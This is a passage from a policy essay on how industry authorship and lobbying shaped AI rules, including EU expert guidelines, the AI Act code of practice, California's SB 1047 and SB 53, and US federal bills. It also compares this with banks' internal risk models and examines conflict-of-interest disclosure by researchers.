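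TC260, China's main committee for AI security standards, works under government supervision. Its published standards list the organisations that drafted them, including companies. Europeans cannot learn this much about JTC 21, but the Chinese lists do not show which company proposed which clause, or whether officials had already decided what it should say.

Some of the committee's texts are also very specific. A 2024 TC260 document on generative AI services calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. Company participation evidently doesn't prevent precise requirements when a government wants them. But precise requirements don't necessarily protect the public, since unacceptable answers here include political speech the Chinese government forbids.

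| Body | Who drafts | What the public can learn about the drafters | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Experts from national standards bodies | No official list of employers | Presumption of conformity once the reference is in the Official Journal |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts from national standards bodies | Some chairs, group leaders and editors | None by itself, but other bodies adopt its texts |
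| NIST | Government staff | The agency responsible, and the comments it received | Voluntary unless a law refers to it |
| TC260 | Companies, institutes and public bodies | The organisations that took part | Mostly voluntary, but regulators can rely on it |

### A joint body for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

None of these committees has written a detailed standard for testing the most capable models. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI held talks on a joint standards body, two months after Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded one under federal oversight.

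Such a body would have knowledge that JTC 21 may lack. Its founders run the models, know how they fail and could compare unpublished results. But it would also concentrate authorship far more than JTC 21 does. Three developers could agree on tests that all of them already pass, or on tests that only they can afford. Their rivalry helped to expose the faults in OpenAI's perplexity proposal, but it would offer little protection against either outcome.

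The body's standards could have legal consequences without a new law. If the three companies agreed on a set of tests, a developer could cite them as industry best practice in its SB 53 framework, and California could then penalise the developer for failing to run them. A rival that wanted to use different tests might have to explain why it had departed from a consensus it had no part in forming.

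The Commission's October proposal could also open a route into European law for technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies. It would allow greater use of these specifications under defined conditions and safeguards. Those conditions will determine whether an outside group must hold a public enquiry and say who employs its authors before the EU can use its work.

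## Whether the resulting rules came out weaker or stricter

Two European texts and one Californian law have enough available drafts to compare versions on the five questions about stringency. Lobbyists, politicians and foreign governments often tried to shape the same text as the people writing it, so the cause of each change needs separate evidence.

### The EU expert group's red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines. In *AI at the service of society* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group and its best-known critic, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted lobbying associations as industry and got 26 industry representatives, half of the group.

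Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. A company employee therefore helped write the strictest part of the text. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are.

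The High-Level Expert Group on AI soon softened its list of unacceptable applications. According to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a leaked early draft named applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) called them "critical concerns" and reported that the group's members had not agreed on how serious they were. The final version of April 2019 no longer contained the expressions "red lines" and "non-negotiable". Its guidance for developers was instead to weigh conflicting principles and document the trade-offs.

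| Proposed red line | Published draft, December 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Scoring in a limited area should be transparent, ideally with an opt-out | Bans scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Identifying people by face | Raises strong concerns where no law clearly warrants it | Bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions |
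| AI that hides what it is | Developers should make sure people know, or can find out | Providers must make sure people know, unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Supports the European Parliament's call for a common binding position | Excludes military systems |

The change weakened the guidelines on only one of the five questions, what developers should do. The other four answers stayed the same, since neither version was binding or set up a check, a duty to publish or a penalty.

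Metzinger blamed the industry members for the change. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Both Metzinger and Pachl had lost the argument, and the draft records a disagreement but not who was on which side. The heading had disappeared before the public consultation began, however, which suggests that the group's members made the change themselves. This is therefore one of the few cases where the effect of authorship is fairly easy to separate from that of outside lobbying, although some of the members were professional lobbyists.

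Academics as well as industry members pushed for deletions. The published draft had a section on long-term concerns, including AI that improves itself without supervision. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in, and the final version mentions the concerns only in a footnote. Floridi had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics, but Klöver and Fanta report no sign that this affected his position.

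Metzinger's broader charge was "ethics-washing", which he defined as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The group had suspended its discussion of new laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, so companies gained some time. But strict rules did follow, which is not what one would expect if the charge were right. In June 2019 the same 52-member group published its second report. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary from an organisation that members of the group founded, lists a ban on mass scoring and a call to define red lines. Access Now's *European Union* praised both, though it objected that the report's main aim was to spread AI as fast as possible.

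A month later Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission president, promised a law on AI. The Commission proposed one in 2021, and the final Act bans or restricts three of the four uses in the table. Elected politicians had restored much of what the expert group had removed. Metzinger had written, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, that realistically only the new Commission could draw convincing red lines. He also called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but the best in the world on the subject.

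The guidelines fit the prediction that company authors weaken rules, but not the exclusion theory, because a voluntary text without red lines puts no burden on smaller rivals. The sequel shows the risk of judging company influence by the first document in a series.

### Drafting the code of practice

The companies had no seats on the panel that wrote the EU's code of practice. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts in September 2024 to write it, and about 1,000 participants could comment, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The 13 included Markus Anderljung, a lead author of "Frontier AI Regulation", and Rishi Bommasani, who went on to help write California's expert report. Ideas from company staff could therefore reach the code through independent scholars who had worked with those staff, but the companies had to request anything else they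 wanted.

The companies had better opportunities than most to ask for changes. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. It found that companies developing general-purpose models attended special workshops with the chairs of the working groups. The reported list of invitees included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, they submitted written questions in advance and voted for one another's, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

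According to Kroet, the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part on equal terms. That is hard to reconcile with holding workshops for only one group. A better defence is that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, as Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google, by contrast, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers, which was true of the process as a whole.

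The clearest example of a weaker clause concerns discrimination. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in papers sent to EU governments to ask that it become an optional risk. The third draft, from March 2025, made that change, so companies had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

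Copyright duties also became weaker. An obligation to carry out "copyright due diligence" on third-party datasets became an obligation to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. One participant from a non-profit said the industry had also resisted external evaluation, but far less than it resisted the copyright duties.

Corporate Europe Observatory published its findings in April 2025, before the final text. The final version, of July 2025, was weaker than the third draft in some places and stricter in others. Birhane and colleagues describe dilution at every stage, which suggests that the text would have become weaker again if companies had continued to get their way. The final version dropped the measure on third-party datasets, but it turned the promise of "reasonable efforts" against copyright-infringing output into a duty to put in place "appropriate and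 proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent it. Providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. On discrimination, this is stricter than the third draft but weaker than the first, because each provider decides which other risks belong on its list.

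The AI Act itself determines which models are covered and how large the fines are, so the code's drafters could not weaken those parts. The dispute over the code was about duties, checks and publication. The final text is fairly strict on checks because it requires outside evaluators, but it is weak on publication, which is limited to summaries.

The code may also differ from the law it is supposed to explain. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy they use to develop a model, while the code allegedly exempts them in certain circumstances. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, the Ombudsman opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026 after a member of the European Parliament complained. The Ombudsman then asked the Commission to explain the discrepancy, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman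 asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

### What pushed the code

Authorship explains little of this, as the 13 authors did not work for the companies. The consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting may be an exception. Sources said that Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) reviewed or summarised some of the written comments, and someone who summarises hundreds of comments has some control over what the drafters notice. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant; Intellera belonged to Accenture, which partnered with several model developers; and CEPS's paying members included Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

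*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman about these ties in June 2025. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants' work. Nobody has identified a clause that changed because of a consultant.

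Lobbying is a better explanation. It had already affected the AI Act, which gives the code its authority. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes how large technology firms, with support from several governments, tried to limit the Act's rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT. The campaign group says this is why so much of the detail ended up in a voluntary code. Because the code was voluntary, a company could threaten not to sign it whether or not its employees helped write it, and Meta's chief lobbyist did so while the experts were still writing. One civil society representative said that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to offer them enough to get them to sign.

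The American government also applied pressure. In February 2025, before the weaker third draft, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that fined or taxed American technology companies, and Vice-President Vance told a summit in Paris that regulation could kill AI. In April, after the third draft, the US Mission to the EU sent a letter calling the code too burdensome, but parts of the final text were stricter than that draft. The Commission also had its own political reasons to be lenient with companies. It had made competitiveness a priority and promised that the code would add no "extra burden".

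In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that other participants praised the process for including so many people, though its speed and technical difficulty kept some from following it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the final code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

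The code's provisions on discrimination and third-party data fit the view that companies weaken rules, though more through access and bargaining power than by writing them. The code gives little support to the exclusion theory, because it allows simpler compliance for small firms.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The change was larger in California, and one part of it can be traced to a letter from Anthropic. As introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, SB 1047 would have created a new state agency for frontier models and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In July, Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if it was amended. The company wanted the state to punish developers for causing a catastrophe rather than enforce detailed safety rules before anything had gone wrong.

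In August, Wiener removed the agency and the perjury clause from the bill, replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", and cut much of the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener said he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, though not all. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Elon Musk of xAI supported the bill.

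Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later, after his expert group had reported, he signed SB 53.

| Question | SB 1047, as vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with yearly revenue over $500 million |
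| What must they do? | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut the model down, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents |
| Who checks? | An outside auditor, every year from 2026 | No outside check required |
| What is made public? | The safety protocol and audit reports, with redactions | The framework and the report on each new model, with redactions |
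| What does a breach cost? | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30%, if the breach caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety | Up to $1 million per violation |

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, then releases it despite an unreasonable risk, and people are hurt. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. Under SB 53, the release would be legal unless it broke the developer's own framework, in which case the fine would be at most $1 million.

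SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few places. It requires a public report on each new model, and the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework even if nobody is harmed. It also has no minimum training cost, so it will still apply when training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs less than $100 million. But it omits the strongest parts of SB 1047, the ban on dangerous releases and the outside audit.

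The companies' positions shifted as the bill changed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August 2025, OpenAI asked him to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a small part of this request: the state may accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. Meta did not endorse the bill, but called it a positive step once it was law.

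The expert report is an unlikely cause of the weaker text, because it recommended third-party assessments and SB 53 does not require them. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a much more likely cause, since it gave Wiener good reason to write a bill that the governor would sign. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills on frontier AI moved towards transparency and away from liability partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. New York's and Michigan's bills had the same emphasis as SB 53, although Newsom's experts were not advising those states.

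Companies, venture capitalists and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had all lobbied for the veto. Newsom's stated objection doesn't show which of them, if any, persuaded him. The August amendments are the only changes between February 2024 and September 2025 with a documented source in a company's text.

California's path fits the weakening prediction on three of the five questions, but it fits the exclusion theory poorly. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 spared small developers, and SB 53 spared more of them. How weak SB 53 looks depends on the comparison, though. SB 1047 never took effect, so before SB 53 California had no state law on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

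### What banks did with their own risk models

SB 53 lets each developer decide how to measure and limit its own risks, and it is too new for anyone to know how well that works. Banking regulators tried a similar approach much earlier, and economists have checked the results loan by loan.

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, money from its owners that can absorb losses. Under the original international rules of 1988, the amount depended on broad categories, so a loan to a sound company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one. From 1996, large banks could use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for trading risks. Basel II, a later set of rules that Germany introduced in 2007, extended this approach to ordinary loans. Once supervisors approve its model, a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula turns the estimate into a capital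 requirement.

A bank saves money by estimating a low probability of default, because the Basel II formula then requires less capital. For a company loan with two and a half years to run, on which the bank would lose 45% in a default, the formula requires capital of about 9.2% of the loan if the bank puts the probability of default within a year at 2%. At 1%, it requires about 7.4%. On €1 billion of such loans, the lower estimate reduces the required capital by €18 million, or about a fifth.

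Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used German data on individual loans to find out whether banks took advantage of this. The banks that chose to use models were larger and had different customers, so comparing them with other banks would have been misleading. But they switched one group of loans at a time, so for a while the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the old fixed weights. Many companies also borrowed from more than one bank, which let the researchers compare loans to the same company under both systems. They needed such comparisons because the financial crisis was raising default rates under both systems in those years.

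In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points lower than the default rates that followed. That is a large error when the estimates are often only 1% or 2%. The loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet required less capital. The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* noted that banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the figures they gave the regulator.

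The published version adds that banks with more to gain understated their risks more, which makes it less likely that the understatement was an innocent forecasting error. It also reports that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. Small banks could rarely afford to build and maintain approved models, so they continued to hold more capital than large ones for the same kind of loan.

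Bank capital rules thus fit both predictions about capture. The requirement became weaker for the firms that could set it themselves, and that right gave large firms an advantage over their rivals. Both effects came from the same clause, which suggests that critics of AI rules need not choose between the two predictions. A safety framework could have a similar result if a large developer wrote a lenient one for itself and a small developer, without the staff to do so, had to follow a stricter standard.

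However, this evidence concerns companies that fill in the details of a rule written by public officials, though banks gave plenty of advice on the Basel rules. It also depends on a long record of outcomes, which AI regulators do not have. Thousands of borrowers default every year, so anyone with the data can compare a bank's predictions with what happened. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand when it is one in a hundred, several decades without a catastrophe would hardly count against its estimate. Supervisors who had approved the banks' models in advance still let the errors through, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a developer's framework.

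In a brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler, more transparent rules would work better than more complex ones. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favoured measures such as the leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, however safe the bank says they are. They also found that banks had less leeway when there was more distance between them and their supervisors. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a fixed test by an outsider, which is cruder than a company's own assessment but harder for the company to manipulate.

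### The bills before Congress

Three bills in the US Congress would leave less of the measuring to the companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the strictest of three federal proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding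 federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both leave testing to independent organisations.

The FRONTIER Act has gone through several versions in six months. It began as the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. In June, the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, some of whom still have duties under SB 53. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet but considered it harmful overall because it would override so much state law.

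On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a narrower version, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The December version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

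OpenAI's June blueprint would have had federal law override state laws on the same risks, but successive drafts moved away from that. The bills also go further than OpenAI on enforcement, since all three include a power to block, while OpenAI would let CAISI only recommend changes. According to a markup of the blueprint on the Institute for Security and Technology's website, OpenAI reduced liability to a single principle and relied on private assessors who did not yet exist. With only about five frontier developers, according to the same markup, government testing might be faster and more independent. The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing and would also spell out the liability.

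The MONITOR Act is closer to the other companies' plans. Anthropic had already offered lawmakers a power to block models as an option, and Demis Hassabis wanted models to pass compulsory tests eventually, though neither proposed putting government evaluators inside companies. The Act's licensing isn't new either. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Some legislators have since moved towards that position, though OpenAI now holds a milder one.

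The SAFE AI Act's most unusual clause would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight of their research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. A few days earlier, OpenAI's leaders had called for developers to agree on common limits among themselves, with no regulator to enforce them.

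Company authors probably had little to do with this shift. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The Trump administration began to restrict releases in June, and the MONITOR Act would in effect turn that practice into law. In November the Democrats won the midterm elections. The companies' proposals may have made strict rules easier to imagine, but these events better explain why legislators now want to go further than the companies proposed.

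So far the bills contradict the prediction that company influence leads to weak rules, though SB 1047 also looked strict before it was amended and vetoed. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican supporter. Apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it became law in March 2027, government evaluators would begin work in September 2028. The White House's task force on AI is moving faster and has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

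## Disclosure, recusal and exclusion

Legislators will keep reading texts by people whom their rules would affect, so they need a way to handle the authors' company ties. They can ask authors to disclose their ties, make anyone with a stake in a decision sit it out (recusal), or refuse to appoint anyone with such ties (exclusion). Disclosure is the most popular option because legislators don't lose any expertise, but it leaves readers to work out what the ties mean.

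### What authors have to declare

Disclosure rules depend mostly on where a text is published. Students edit most American law reviews, and they have seldom asked authors who funded their work. *Disclosure, Scholarly Ethics, and the Future of Law Reviews* cites a finding that only 5.5% of law review articles in 2008 acknowledged financial support. Perhaps half of the funders were universities, so about 3% of articles named another kind of funder. Legal research is cheap, so many of the articles that acknowledged no support probably had none, but readers couldn't tell which ones because virtually no law review had a disclosure policy.

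In 2016 four law professors tried to fill the gap for their own field. Feldman, Lemley and colleagues (2016), in *Open Letter on Ethical Norms in Intellectual Property Scholarship*, worried about companies paying for research on patent policy in which they had a stake. Among other things, the signatories promised to:

- name the funders of each piece of research
- list relevant funding and paid consulting on a public web page, unless it came to less than $1,000
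- refuse research whose conclusions a funder dictates
- refuse research that a third party can block before publication, except to protect individuals' privacy or confidentiality
- try to share enough data for others to repeat an empirical study

The ban on prior approval would stop a signatory from writing a paper with most company researchers, because their employers have to approve publication. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was redacted to protect trade secrets, would probably violate the ban too.

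The letter does not require signatories to disclose shares, although Feldman and colleagues suggested that professional bodies look into the matter. A professor who signs the letter must disclose earning $2,000 for advising an AI developer, but need not disclose owning $20 million of shares in a developer they co-founded. This is a large gap in AI, because founders and early staff often hold most of their wealth in shares.

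The Association of American Law Schools' guidance covers shares. It tells law professors to disclose any personal economic interest in what they write about, unless the interest is modest or remote in time (quoted in Harrison and Mashburn 2017, *Moonlighting Sonata*). A professor who must keep a client's name secret may describe the client in general terms. Harrison and Mashburn point out that practising lawyers face a stricter rule. A lawyer who can't reveal enough for a client to give informed consent must turn the client down, whereas a professor may publish anyway and disclose less.

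Computer science has no common rule on declaring conflicts of interest. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, did not require a conflict-of-interest statement in its code of ethics when Bosten and Kleinberg examined the field in 2025. They found it ironic that the same researchers have to declare their conflicts when they submit to a journal, and proposed adding a statement or checkbox to the ACL's submission form. NeurIPS already requires authors of accepted papers to declare funding and competing interests.

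| Where the text appears | What authors must declare | What readers can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Most law reviews | Traditionally nothing | Grants, clients, shares |
| ACL conferences | No conflict-of-interest statement | Any tie beyond the listed affiliation |
| NeurIPS | Funding and competing interests | Ties that authors leave out |
| Medical journals that use the standard international form | Support for the work, plus related payments and shares over the past three years | Older ties, and ties that authors leave out |
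| The main computer science preprint server | No conflict-of-interest statement | Any tie beyond the listed affiliation |

Medicine also has a way to check what authors disclose. As Feldman and colleagues describe, American law makes drug companies report their gifts to doctors, down to the price of a lunch, and the news organisation ProPublica publishes the data. AI companies don't have to report what they give professors. Disclosure forms therefore depend on authors remembering and honestly reporting their ties, and the social media papers with undeclared ties show how often this fails.

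Competition lawyers have argued for years about technology companies' money. In 2025, the Academic Society for Competition Law (ASCOLA) strengthened its 2018 policy, and ProMarket interviewed two of the drafters, Magali Eben and Giorgio Monti. The policy requires only disclosure and doesn't bar anyone from publishing or speaking because they have a funder. It covers interviews and social media as well as papers, and encourages members to press conference organisers, editors and referees to disclose too. Very few of the jurisdictions that answered ASCOLA's questionnaire had any disclosure rules.

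Eben and Monti began the interview with their own disclosures. Monti sometimes writes paid legal opinions for companies and is a fellow of a think tank with some private funders. He therefore has a personal reason to prefer a policy that excludes nobody, and readers can allow for it because he disclosed it.

Spoken advice is harder to cover with disclosure rules. When Congressman Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, invited academics to a discussion of AI on Capitol Hill, he said they would "bring some objectivity". According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, Khanna did not disclose that more than two-thirds of them had ties to large technology firms. Journal rules would not have required disclosure at that meeting, even if every journal in the table had adopted the medical form.

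### Seventeen authors and a disclaimer

In 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, 17 scholars published "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" online. They argued that scientific understanding should guide AI policy, and that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting a "highly committal" measure to address it. The article, whose first author was Rishi Bommasani, listed its authors by their university posts.

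Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reported in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that five of the 17 also had undisclosed ties to companies that future AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice-president of AI research. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl).

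The original article had no notice about missing affiliations. In October 2024 its authors added one, which said that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" besides their university posts and that the article expressed only their personal views. It did not name those authors or the companies. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues wrote that the conflicts were therefore still undisclosed. They also thanked two of the 17, Bommasani and Dawn Song, for discussions.

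The notice would not meet the 2016 letter's standard, because Feldman and colleagues ruled out a general statement that a scholar receives money from various sources. Under the same letter, the four founders would have had to disclose any salary or consulting fee, but not their shares. The medical form would have covered all five. In July 2025, a revised version of the article appeared in *Science*, which requires authors to declare competing interests.

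Many AI researchers would have known where Pineau worked, and a web search would have revealed the other ties. But the article addressed policymakers, who were less likely to know and had no particular reason to search. Casper and colleagues argue that a policymaker might have read the article very differently if it had disclosed the ties.

They also have a point about the content, since companies facing regulation have often asked for more evidence first. Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations urging caution and invite readers to guess the source. One comes from a doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, one from members of Congress writing about AI in 2024, and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. Monti's impression, which he stressed was not a finding, is that funded research in competition law also often urges agencies to do more economic analysis before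 they act. He calls this "raising agencies' costs", because each case then takes longer and the agency brings fewer cases.

However, Casper and colleagues name no company tie for the other 12 authors, who made the same argument. One of them, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, had defended a similar position in a book. The article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, but didn't say what regulators should do about either. Li later co-led the California working group, whose report recommended third-party assessments that SB 53 left out. Her stake in a company evidently didn't stop her from backing a stricter measure than the legislature would pass. The report's title page didn't mention World Labs either.

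Casper and colleagues also offer legislators a way to judge the argument in "A Path" that would give the same answer whether five of its authors had company ties or none did. They separate rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register a model or report an accident. Thin evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but not a reporting duty, because governments get the evidence from reports.

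### What readers do with a disclosure

For disclosure to work, readers have to notice it and then discount the text by roughly the right amount. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested the second step in 2012 by sending American specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding source. The 269 doctors who replied were less willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial than after one funded by the National Institutes of Health, with an odds ratio of 0.52. If half of them would have reached a given level of willingness after the publicly funded trial, about a third would have reached it after the company-funded one.

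The doctors paid attention to the funding disclosures, but they marked down rigorous trials about as much as poor ones, although a large, careful trial leaves a sponsor less room to distort the result. They seem to have treated the disclosure as a measure of a study's quality, even though they had better evidence of that quality.

In a similar experiment on policy research, described by ProMarket, Barrios and other economists showed experts and members of the American public short descriptions of papers, some with a conflict of interest. The public discounted the conflicted papers more than the experts did, and experts discounted them less in their own field than in others. The economists suggest that people find it hard to believe a colleague is biased. Experts may also feel able to judge the argument for themselves. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Eben, however, said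 she was, if anything, more suspicious in her own field, because she knows who is likely to have had funding.

If the same holds for AI, the people best able to spot a slanted proposal may be the least inclined to look for one, while a legislator may dismiss a sound proposal because of its author's employer. Readers of Jared Kaplan's disclosure about training compute could see that he worked at Anthropic, but a legislator who dismissed it for that reason would have missed the most useful fact anyone had published about the 10²⁶ threshold.

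### What authors do after disclosing

Harrison and Mashburn raise a different worry, that a professor who has warned readers of a possible bias may feel less obliged to guard against it. They don't think scholars would do this consciously, and they allow that an author might instead take extra care to prove the warning wrong. In 2017 they could see no answer to the question.

In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Each volunteer got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some of the advisers paid for high guesses worked under a rule that their pay be disclosed to the volunteer.

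| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

When the guessers knew about the incentive, they trusted the advice less, and the gap between suggestion and guess grew by $2.67. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so disclosure left them with more money and the guessers with less.

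Advisers in the coin-jar experiment have no reputation to protect and will never meet the guessers again, whereas a researcher who exaggerates may lose the respect of colleagues for years. A researcher can also exaggerate more subtly, for example by choosing which tests to recommend. Nobody has run the experiment with people who write AI policy, so its numbers don't apply to them, but it does refute the assumption that disclosure can do no harm.

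The advisers also had no way to refuse the incentive. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice in experiments published in 2014 and found that those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid having one. Feldman and colleagues similarly argued that researchers may turn down money if they will have to disclose it to a journal. Disclosure may discourage conflicts among professors, who can decline a consulting contract, but it is much less likely to do so among staff researchers, who can't decline a salary and keep their jobs.

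Harrison and Mashburn's main objection to disclosure is that it leaves the risk with readers. A warning label makes sense on a toy with small parts, because a parent can easily keep the toy away from a baby. It would make no sense to sell cars with a warning label instead of airbags, because a driver can't do much about other people's mistakes. They think a reader of conflicted scholarship is like the driver. A reader who learns that a paper's author advises a developer still doesn't know which sentence to distrust, and would have to redo the work to find out.

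That comparison is convincing for an unsupported judgement, such as where to set a revenue cutoff. It is less convincing when the author publishes figures that outsiders can examine, as OpenAI did for its perplexity proposal. The data-sharing promise in the 2016 letter may therefore protect readers better than the letter's rules on money.

Harrison and Mashburn conclude that scholars should generally choose between scholarly integrity and outside pay beyond expenses. Monti disagrees. Universities in many countries are short of money, and he thinks it unwise to omit a paper just because it has a funder. He would worry if one side's money filled the journals. Eben adds that outside funders often bring data as well as money, and that nobody has a reliable way to measure how much a given tie should count against a paper. But Monti also said safeguards need to be "richer than just disclosure",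 such as a guarantee that researchers may publish findings their funder dislikes.

### Sitting out a decision

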